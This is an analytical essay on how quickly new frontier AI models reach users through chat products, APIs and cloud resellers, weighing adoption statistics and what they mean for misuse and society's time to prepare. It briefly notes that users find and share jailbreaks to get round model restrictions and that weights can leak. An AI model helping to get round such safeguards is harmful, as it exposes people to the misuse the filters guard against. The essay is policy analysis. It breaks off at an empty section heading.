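# How fast and how widely new frontier AI models reach users through chat products and APIs

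## How a new model gets from the developer to its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it comes out. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, debug a program and explain a court ruling. Only a few companies build such models. The best known include OpenAI, which opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini.

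Most people use frontier AI models as hosted models, which run on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. The user sends a request over the internet and receives the model's answer, but never a copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

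Users reach a hosted model mainly through a chat product or an API (application programming interface). A chat product is an app or website such as ChatGPT, while an API lets other software send requests to the model. API customers usually pay by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word.

An AI model is separate from the product built around it, though people often talk about them as the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with an example from OpenAI. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. Such a system may also contain filters that block harmful requests or answers. A developer can therefore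 change what users get by altering the system around the model, without training a new one.

### The stages of a release

According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specification. It is hard to say which day a model is finished. The company's own staff are usually the first to use it.

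Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, calls this stage internal deployment, when the developer makes a system available only within its own organisation. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it lasts weeks or months for the most advanced models. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The public therefore learns of a capability some time after it first exists. The adaptation window is the period from when a capability first exists to when it is widely available, during which software makers, hospitals, banks and governments can prepare for it.

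Outside testers and selected partners who want the model for their own work may also get early access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Release only to approved organisations or verified users is called gated access, and a model can stay at that stage while a more restricted version goes on general sale. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 went first to partners in a programme named Project Glasswing, while the public version, Claude Fable 5, carried safety classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous content.

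The developer largely decides whether to go further. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold for dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards needed, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

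General release then happens through several channels, sometimes all on the same day. In the chat product, access depends on the user's plan. Paying subscribers commonly get a new model before free users, though OpenAI gave GPT-5 to every ChatGPT user at launch. According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI releases GPT-5*, subscribers to the Plus plan got more usage, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan got a stronger version. In the API, anyone whose account the developer accepts can send requests and pay for what they use.

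Cloud companies also resell the models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Amazon, which both own stakes in Anthropic, resell its models through their cloud marketplaces. When Fable 5 came out, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through Amazon's own service, Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, and through a platform that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for (AWS, 2026). The developer's rules can still apply to resold models. When AWS (2026) announced the later Fable 5.1, it told customers that Anthropic's extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply to the model wherever a company offers it.

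The last channel, and the hardest to see from outside, is products that other firms build with the model. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) gives examples including a retailer's customer service bot and an advertising agency's reporting tool. A shopper who asks the retailer's bot about a refund may be using Claude without knowing it and without an Anthropic account.

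### Default models and routing

Most chat users do not choose a model, so their messages go to the default set by the provider. A new model that is only an option in the menu can therefore receive little traffic, whereas making it the default immediately moves these users to it.

Since August 2025, the default in ChatGPT has often been a mixture of models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 consists of a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model that works through harder ones at length before answering, and a router, which is software that picks between them for each request. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions handle further requests. OpenAI also keeps training the router on signals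 from real use, including when people switch models by hand, so the same question from the same account may go to a different model a month later.

OpenAI said it introduced routing for convenience. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the old menu of models was a "very confusing mess" (Fortune, 2025). In November 2025, OpenAI kept the automatic choice between models in GPT-5.1 and also gave the fast model some ability to reason when a question required it. This combination confused even the software developer and writer Willison (2025) until he found the passage explaining it.

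"GPT-5" on the screen could mean the reasoning model at full effort or a mini version that answered after the user reached a usage limit. This makes it harder to tell what a release has given users.

Users don't have to do anything when a provider changes the default model. A phone app relies on a model running on the provider's servers, so when the provider replaces that model, every account gets the new one with its next message. Providers can add new functions the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging its ordinary chat product with Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks by reading files and operating other applications. According to Rijo, people can now move from a simple question to a multi-step task in one conversation.

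Hosting a model lets its provider give every user a new capability overnight. It also lets the provider withdraw the model, tighten its filters or close an account in an afternoon. Installed software stays as it is until someone updates it, which many people put off for years. Developers have even less control over downloaded weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, that the models' safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody monitors the use.

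The arrangement creates risks for customers who build on it. Rijo highlights two risks from Anthropic's stock market filing: usage limits may change, and the company may retire models that other firms' workflows still depend on. API customers have somewhat more control than chat users, since they normally name the model in each request and can stay with an older one until the provider switches it off.

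### What the usage figures count

Companies publish several kinds of number about all this, and the numbers count different things.

Weekly active users are the accounts or people that a company counts as having used its product at least once in a week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a user as active if they sent at least one message in the seven days before the start of the month. Monthly active users are counted the same way over a month, so a product's monthly figure will be at least as large as its weekly one. Someone who asks a chatbot one question every month appears in every monthly count but only about a quarter of weekly counts.

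Tokens measure the volume of text a model reads and writes, and they are the usual unit of price. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 launched in the API at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. At those prices, a request with a 3,000-word document (about 4,000 tokens) and a 750-word reply (about 1,000 tokens) costs around nine cents, provided the model writes nothing else before its answer. Token counts don't directly measure how many people use a model, because a single automated program can process more text in a night than a great many chat users do.

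Paying subscribers are accounts on a plan with a regular fee. The number of subscribers shows how many customers found the product worth the money, but it leaves out free users and does not measure how much subscribers use the product.

OpenAI's published usage data, which run to September 2026, cover only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. The data exclude accounts that employers and universities manage.

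### Four meanings of reach

When a company announces that a model has reached hundreds of millions of people, it could mean any of four things.

Reaching users could mean letting them use the model if they wish. This can happen in a day because the users already have accounts and the developer only has to change its servers.

Reaching users could also mean that they have used the model at least once in some period, which is what an active-user count measures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. That share roughly matches the 700 million weekly active users in OpenAI's article on the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*. If the two figures are based on the same count, "adopted" includes someone who sends one message a week.

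Showing that people use a model regularly requires data that follow the same people over time. In OpenAI's June 2026 analysis, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures probably overstate regular use a little. The sample omits people who sent nothing in the 28 days after opening an account, and the count of tasks is cumulative, so it includes tasks a user tried only once.

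Plans, limits and routing all restrict use of a model's strongest capabilities. A free user whose request goes to a mini version is included in the weekly count of GPT-5 users, but has not used the abilities that made GPT-5 a frontier model. Even a subscriber with access to the strongest version may not use those abilities, because they may only ask for simple tasks such as shortening emails.

Reach is the number of people who can use a model or have used it at least once in a given period. Use intensity is how much and how often they use it, and how demanding their tasks are. Diffusion, a term economists use for the spread of any technology, means that people start using a capability rather than just having access to it.

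### Misuse uplift, and three views of what reach means

A product with a vast number of users will have some who want to defraud, hack or injure other people, but their use of the model does not show that it made them more dangerous. Misuse uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm when they have the model, compared with having only their other tools. Suppose a would-be fraudster has a 10% chance of success with a search engine and some templates from a web forum, and a 12% chance with a chatbot added. The uplift is two percentage points, no matter how much of the work the chatbot did.

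The comparison depends on the person. An explanation that would help a beginner a lot may add little for an expert, which is why tests of dangerous capability often focus on novices. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The comparison also changes over time. Once a capable open-weight model is free to download, it becomes one of the person's other tools, so a hosted model of similar ability provides less uplift.

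What follows, then, for misuse and for the time to prepare, when a new model becomes available to a billion people?

One view is that a publicly released model reaches users almost immediately, because they already have accounts and don't need to install anything, so society's time to adapt runs out more or less on launch day. Another is that access spreads much faster than use, because people and organisations take years to change how they work, so society has more time than one would expect from the launch-day figures. A third is that the size of the audience matters little for misuse, which depends on whether the few people with both the will and the skill to do serious harm gain access.

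## The case that release to the public is almost immediate diffusion

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, concludes in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of the US population, while electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of US households and the telephone took about six. This comparison is a natural starting point for the argument that releasing a model to the public is almost immediate diffusion.

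### Epoch AI's historical comparison

The historical data come from a graph by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of US households that had various technologies over the past century or so. Epoch AI worked out how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, then fitted a line for each threshold and extended the lines to 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The line for 70% falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. For a technology launched in 2022, the lines give about 8 years to reach 10% adoption, about 10.5 to reach 30% and about 13 to reach 70%.

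Epoch AI estimated ChatGPT's side of the comparison by combining the number of weekly users that OpenAI reported with the US share of visits to the ChatGPT website. On this basis, ChatGPT passed 10% about four times as fast as the trend predicted. Epoch AI also estimates that ChatGPT passed 30% about six months later, which looks too high. Its own figures of 500 million users worldwide in April 2025 and a US share of 15.7% give about 79 million people, or 23% of the population. The 10% figure, however, may be too low. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey from the second half of 2024 in which 18% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week.

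This compares people with households, which probably favours the older technologies. A family of four with one radio counted as a household with a radio, whereas a family of four in which only the teenager uses ChatGPT adds one user and three non-users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the problem by using surveys of adults aged 18 to 64 for every technology, taken the same length of time after its first mass-market product. In the US, adoption of AI is still higher than adoption of the personal computer or the internet was at that point.

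The choice of older technologies is a bigger worry. The graph mostly covers successful consumer goods, and Epoch AI kept only those that reached all four thresholds. That excludes the internet, arguably the closest comparison to ChatGPT, because it was still below 70% when the data ended in 2005. Epoch AI acknowledges the selection bias but says it doesn't substantially change the conclusions.

Adoption has also sped up less than the graph suggests. Epoch AI found no decline in the time technologies took to reach the 10% threshold, so earlier technologies had also needed roughly 8 years. In 2008 Felton sketched a rougher chart of how quickly technologies had reached 80% of US households. According to *Regarding the graph of technological adoption* (2008), radio, although it dates from around 1922, reached that level fastest, ahead of the microwave oven, the video recorder, colour television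 and the cellphone.

Radio could spread so fast because it needed little besides electricity. The blog Observational Epidemiology (2012) estimated from the graph that radio reached almost every home with electricity in about a decade. A reader of another blog, Statistical Modeling (2012), made the more general point that products spread faster when they are small and cheap and don't depend on new infrastructure. Cellphones, for example, were useful at once because they could call into the existing phone system. The history is therefore fairly good evidence for the claim that matters for hosted AI, which is that a product spreads quickly once the infrastructure it needs is in place, though it is poor evidence that technology spreads faster every decade.

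The result also depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, adds about two years and still leaves AI well ahead of the trend. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) counts from GPT-2 in February 2019, which it treats as equivalent to the first mass-market PCs in 1977 and the commercial internet in 1995. About seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed US adults were using generative AI for their jobs. The internet had reached 42% after six years, and the PC 25% after seven. The paper calls the spread of AI at work "fast but not without precedent".

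GPT-2 is an odd starting point for measuring the effect of a public release, though, because most of the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT went into making models good enough for a mass-market product. Counted from ChatGPT's launch, AI took about three and a half years to reach the share of workers that the internet reached in six. That is clearly faster, but less than twice as fast, compared with four times as fast in the household comparison.

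### Why hosting removes the old delays

The telephone dates from 1876, but landlines did not reach 80% of US households until the 1960s. The World Economic Forum (2018) says this was partly because companies had to build a huge amount of infrastructure, and because connecting homes to a network gets harder and more expensive towards the end (the "last-mile problem"). A telephone was also of little use until other people had one. People can use a hosted model through the connections and devices they already have, and it is useful even if they don't know anyone else who uses it.

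In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation for what they call AI's "unprecedented adoption speed". They cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. They think people took AI up quickly because it is useful for many things, works on existing digital infrastructure and needs no special training, since users can type or speak to it.

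Adoption can be very quick in a group that already has the devices and many uses for the product. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at a US liberal arts college and found that the share who had started using generative AI for their studies rose from 9.4% before spring 2023 to 82.7% by autumn 2024. Probably few technologies have spread through a student body that fast, though the earlier figure relies on students' memories of when they started, and the survey covered only one college.

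The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *Power to the people* that the models are cheap or free, that anyone can reach them through a web address, and that even the rich can't buy a better one: "Bill Gates talks to GPT 4o just like you do."

This was an exaggeration even in the spring of 2025, when Karpathy wrote it. One Useful Thing's *Mass Intelligence* points out that until GPT-5 was released that August, access to the best models generally cost $20 to $200 a month, and few subscribers knew which model to pick. OpenAI tried to fix both problems with GPT-5. Falling costs had made it affordable to give more away. GPT-4 cost around $50 per million tokens at release, while GPT-5 nano, a more capable model, cost about 14 cents.

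Karpathy expected things to change once money could buy a dramatically better model. In 2026, access to some models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, depended on approval as well as money.

The comparison with electricity and radio may understate how fast a new model spreads today, because ChatGPT had to build its user base from nothing and its later models are released to people who already use it. Even free updates to installed software spread slowly by comparison. Epoch AI notes that iOS 18 took around five weeks to replace iOS 17 on half of eligible iPhones, and around five months to reach 70%. On this view, ChatGPT spent its first two years building a distribution channel that can now deliver a new model to users in a day.

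*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) measures diffusion in this sense, estimating how many people spoke a language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model from 2020 to 2024. Mobile phones, PCs and electric vehicles started slowly and followed an S-shaped curve, but language models took off immediately, in what the paper calls "hyper-growth". Part of the difference comes from the measure. A phone counts when somebody buys it, while a new model counts for all the speakers of its languages as soon as it is available, including those who never open it.

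### Uneven access

Occhini and colleagues also found 2,171 languages with no model on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. Chittagonian, which has around 13 million speakers, had one model. Karpathy's remark that the models speak anyone's native language is true only of the better-served languages.

Appel and colleagues similarly qualify their claim about speed by showing that use is uneven across countries. They divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Israel scores 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scores 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore uses Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. These figures cover only one company's chat product, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds a similar pattern for AI in general, with adoption above 50%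 in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and below 10% in many poorer countries.

Use also differs widely within rich regions. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that 49.0% of people with high education in the EU used generative AI in 2025, against 22.3% of those with low education. It adds that comparing technologies by time since launch confuses how fast a technology spreads with how unequally it spreads.

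This matters a great deal for who benefits from AI but less for misuse, because an attacker in one country can harm people in another, including people who have never used the model.

### When the adaptation window closes

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why a dangerous capability that only one company has at first eventually reaches many others. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing power to train it. Better chips and algorithms keep raising f, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, and the performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

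The biggest spenders therefore discover most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow as the cost falls. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train at first would cost $1 million four years later. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a "critical period", in which society can build defences.

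In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a similar idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the gap between frontier models and models that have already spread widely. Because of this gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and have time to prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available or by forecasting the capability sooner. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

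Years may sound reassuring, but they are the time it takes for other people to train or download an equivalent model. Pilz and colleagues start from the simplifying assumption that people can use only models they train themselves, and later relax it, noting that APIs also give access to people who could never afford the training. Taking hosted access seriously leads to the following argument:

1. To misuse a capability, a person needs a model's answers or actions, not a copy of the model.
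2. A hosted launch gives those answers and actions to anyone with an account.
3. So the capability is open to misuse from the hosted launch, even if equally capable open weights are years away.
4. Society therefore has to prepare before the hosted launch, not before the open weights arrive.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from developing a capability, through diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. Diffusion here means availability rather than use, so a hosted launch achieves it immediately.

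Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt at the later stages of the chain. Companies can counter phishing, for instance, by making their employees' contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise suspicious messages and limiting who can open sensitive files. But identifying a threat, choosing a response and putting it into practice can be slow. Measures against smoking took decades to put in place after its dangers were widely understood.

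If the argument is right, the time to prepare shrinks from years to the weeks or months when a developer keeps a model in-house or shares it only with selected partners. The time may be even shorter for outsiders, who can hardly prepare for a model they haven't heard of, as was the case with Mythos Preview.

Almost immediate diffusion would also weaken a defence that Pilz and colleagues hope for. Because of the performance effect, leading developers should always have stronger models than most attackers can build, and could use them to find security holes before attackers do. That advantage shrinks if attackers can rent the strongest model.

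### What safeguards and revocable access preserve

The second step of the argument is the weakest, because an account gives its holder only what the provider allows, which may be less than the model can do. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages and cutting off customers who break the rules. Toner also sees value in the usual practice of keeping frontier weights private, with open equivalents following months or years later. Fable 5 was released to the public with filters meant to delay the spread of some of its capabilities.

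How much of the window stays open after launch depends on the capability. A request for help making a pathogen more dangerous is fairly easy to recognise, although Bernardi and colleagues warn that blocking questions about virology can also hinder students and scientists. But a polite email asking a colleague to pay an invoice looks much the same whether an accountant or a fraudster requested it. Filters can do little about such uses, so the window for them closes on launch day.

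Even good safeguards can fail. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and can share them. A provider can close an account to prevent further requests, but the user keeps any answers already received. Model weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did online a week after the company made the model available to researchers on request. Still, a provider that keeps its weights secure can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it.

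Safeguards also matter much less once open-weight models of similar ability are available. Toner warns that even the time before then may be too short, particularly if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

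## The case that access spreads much faster than use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the important delays in the spread of AI come after people get access to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when the technology changes fast. The argument that AI capabilities spread almost as soon as they are released counts a capability as having spread once people can use it.

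They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They think AI will probably spread as those technologies did, with people in control of it, and that it won't remake society by itself as a superintelligence. They present this as the median outcome and say they can't be certain of it.

### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" to mean developing products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision to use such a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of the technology through the economy, and the technology has most of its effect only at this stage.

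Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and a later stage of adaptation, when organisations and institutions change to suit the technology. The two stages have different measures and different causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
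| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score therefore shows progress in invention and little else. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A law firm needs a product that does its work and rarely cites made-up cases. Developers may only discover such a product's flaws once people use it, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Narayanan says this is one reason self-driving cars took decades.

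The usual example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they redesigned their factories around many small motors, which required new buildings and new ways of organising work and took a generation.

Hosting speeds up only part of this process. A provider can't rewrite a hospital's rules on patient records or decide what a law firm should charge for work that now takes an hour instead of a day.

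### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL and set out the views behind it. They call advanced AI transformative, and expect its capabilities "to continue improving quickly" and highly capable models to stay widely available. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of a "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. The new essay takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and proposes to measure progress towards it.

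The concession is smaller than it may look, because the 2025 essay already allowed that a normal technology could be transformative. Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will. But the four theses that open the later essay give no timescale, whereas the 2025 essay said decades. This makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test, since it would fit a delay of five years or forty.

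Kapoor and colleagues also treat the delays as something people can shorten. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery, new medicines will still have to go through clinical trials that take years, so they ask how testing could become faster. If governments and companies take their advice, the gap between access and use will shrink.

Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that some of the delay comes from the models themselves. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises a similar test from November 2026, in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

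How long society has to prepare depends partly on why companies use AI lightly. If it's because their staff and procedures change slowly, a better model won't make much difference in the short run. But if it's because AI can't yet do the work, the next release could quickly lead them to use it more.

### Reasoning models before and after GPT-5

Some of the best evidence that people don't use the models they have access to comes from ChatGPT's reasoning models. In August 2025 Sam Altman said that before GPT-5, under 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used one on a given day. Plus use was this low even though subscribers were paying for access to reasoning models and only had to pick one from a menu.

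A few days after GPT-5 came out, the share had risen at least sevenfold among free users, to 7%, and more than tripled among Plus subscribers, to 24%.

The figures from before the launch support Narayanan and Kapoor, because reasoning models had been available for months and few people used them. But the increase came far too quickly for slow learning or organisational change to explain it. GPT-5's router had started choosing the reasoning model for people, so the main obstacle for many of them was probably having to pick it from a menu, and a provider can remove that kind of obstacle for everyone in a day.

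It can't remove all of them this way. Even after the change, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model on a given day, and some of those who did may have been trying out a new product. The router also selects the model without changing what people ask.

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) still put regular users of reasoning modes at a small fraction of all users. It is hard to tell how much this changed in 2026, because the charts in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* don't show how many free users rely on reasoning or agents. They sort messages by topic, purpose and type of user, and they leave out Codex, the company's coding agent. The question has also become less clear since GPT-5.1, because the fast model can now do some reasoning.

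### Paying users and ordinary requests

The share of ChatGPT users who pay has hardly changed. Based on figures reported at the time, it was 5.5% in January 2024 (6 million of 110 million users), 4.0% in April 2025 (20 million of 500 million), and 5.6% in February 2026 (50 million of 900 million). Epoch AI's figure of 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 is 5% of the about 700 million weekly users that month.

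The numbers of free and paying ChatGPT users both grew about eightfold in two years, and about 95% of users were still on the free version. This fits the view that most people want only modest help from AI, but it is weak evidence because the free version improved so much over the same period, especially with GPT-5. The mix of users has also changed. Epoch AI reports that by late 2025 India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the US. If newer users are less able or willing to pay, the share who pay could be rising among long-time users even though the overall share is steady.

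Practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests on individual ChatGPT plans and coding help only 4.6%, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). In Epoch AI's late 2025 poll, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look something up, and 18% had used it for technical tasks. Epoch AI asks how much frontier progress matters to such users, since developers aim for high scores on tests of programming, advanced science and difficult mathematics. It adds that models with high scores also tend to be better at finding information, so ordinary users may still benefit.

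Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the share of requests about work has fallen too, from 51.6% to 32.2%. This probably doesn't mean that ChatGPT is becoming less important for work. The total number of requests grew, so the number about work may have grown even as their share fell. OpenAI's figures also leave out employers' accounts and Codex, where many people with demanding tasks would have gone. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

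A better way to study depth of use is to follow the same people for years. Epoch AI has collected ChatGPT activity records from 5,000 members of a US survey panel, covering December 2022 to December 2025. Records are more reliable than memory, and these include the months before and after GPT-5's release. But everyone in the sample was still using ChatGPT in 2026 and agreed to share their history. The sample leaves out people who tried it in 2023 and gave up, so the data will tend to overstate how long people kept using ChatGPT after signing up.

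### How much work involves AI

In a quarterly survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in the second half of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

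Nearly four in ten workers use AI for their jobs in a given week, but only about one in sixteen working hours involves it.

The FRED Blog says that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the increase seems to be small. If people who use AI at work have average hours, AI assisted about 14.5% of their working time at the start and 16% at the end. On this rough calculation, about three quarters of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from more people using AI, and the rest came from people using it more.

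Even so, the latest figure is almost twice the top of the range Narayanan cites in his slides, an estimate that AI was involved in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Some of the difference may come from how the surveys measured hours.

Workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them rose from 1.62% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In a 40-hour week, that is an increase from 39 minutes to 52 for the average worker, including those who don't use AI. The estimates don't show what workers did with the time.

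The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses the same survey to measure which parts of a job involve AI. The survey asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. The paper describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But under 3% of tasks have at least half of the people who do them using AI, and no task has more than 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, different workers use it for different tasks.

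Some details fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account very well. One prediction, based on the tasks each occupation involves, put AI use among medical secretaries and administrative assistants at 61%, but the actual figure is 16.8%. The St. Louis Fed notes that adoption is much lower than predicted in jobs built around sensitive records, and that privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter a great deal for similar tasks. A better model would do little to loosen the limits that privacy rules place on use.

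Learning seems to matter as well. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explain little of the difference between people doing similar work. The researchers think that learning what AI is good for takes effort, and that people who have made the effort in one area then use AI in others. Heavy users may simply be people who liked AI from the start, but if the researchers are right, people should keep finding more uses for AI for some time, even without new models.

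Use may be deepening faster than the work figures suggest. The share of US adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Frequent use can still be shallow if it consists of a quick question every day. But some organisations change very quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. These researchers are hardly typical, since their company builds the agents and employs people who know how to use them, but their example shows that heavy use doesn't have to take decades to develop.

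### Why a lone attacker faces fewer delays

The main objection to this argument is that it is mostly about organisations. A person planning a fraud or a cyberattack needs no procurement process, training programme or legal approval. The years a bank takes to adopt AI are therefore a poor guide to how soon such a person could use a new model.

Even people with ordinary jobs often start using AI at work without waiting for their employers to provide it. In a March 2026 poll by Ipsos, half of the Americans who used AI for work relied entirely on personal subscriptions or free access, and a third used a service their employer provided. The St. Louis Fed also found surprisingly high use in some occupations, such as special education teachers (70.9%) and people who repair computers and office machines (75.7%). Its explanation is that workers with freedom over how they do their jobs often find uses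 for AI that nobody predicted. The same may be true of attackers, who generally have that freedom.

Most of the delays in Narayanan's scheme would affect an attacker less than a company. Privacy rules don't restrain someone stealing the records. Reliability matters less when failure has minor consequences. A hospital can't use a tool that gives dangerous advice one time in twenty, but a fraudster sending ten thousand messages can tolerate some bad ones.

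Reliability matters more in an attack with many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt, it succeeds only about 35% of the time. Attackers also have to learn what the tools can do. How long that takes is unclear, since surveys of workers don't cover criminals, and one skilled person can write instructions for many others. Criminal groups probably adopt the tools more slowly than individuals but faster than companies, because a large fraud operation has to train staff and change routines but has no compliance department.

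Averages are also a poor guide to what a small minority is doing. If 0.5% of 500 million people use a reasoning model on a given day, that is 2.5 million people. The low figures from before GPT-5 show that most users weren't using the strongest models, but not whether the few people who wanted to cause serious harm were using them.

The argument is much stronger for other harms. AI can't replace most of a company's staff until the company reorganises its work, and a court can't depend on AI for its rulings until judges start using it. Slow adoption gives people time to notice these changes and respond.

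Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They don't claim that slow diffusion protects society from attackers. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence. Narayanan opposes relying on nonproliferation, which means keeping capable models from most people, because he thinks it would make any shock more sudden.

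But organisations have to do most of the work of building resilience, and they face all the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital may need a year to approve an AI tool that looks for weaknesses in its network. An attacker can start looking for the same weaknesses the day a suitable model comes out, if the provider's safeguards allow it.

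## The case that misuse depends on who gains access, not on how many

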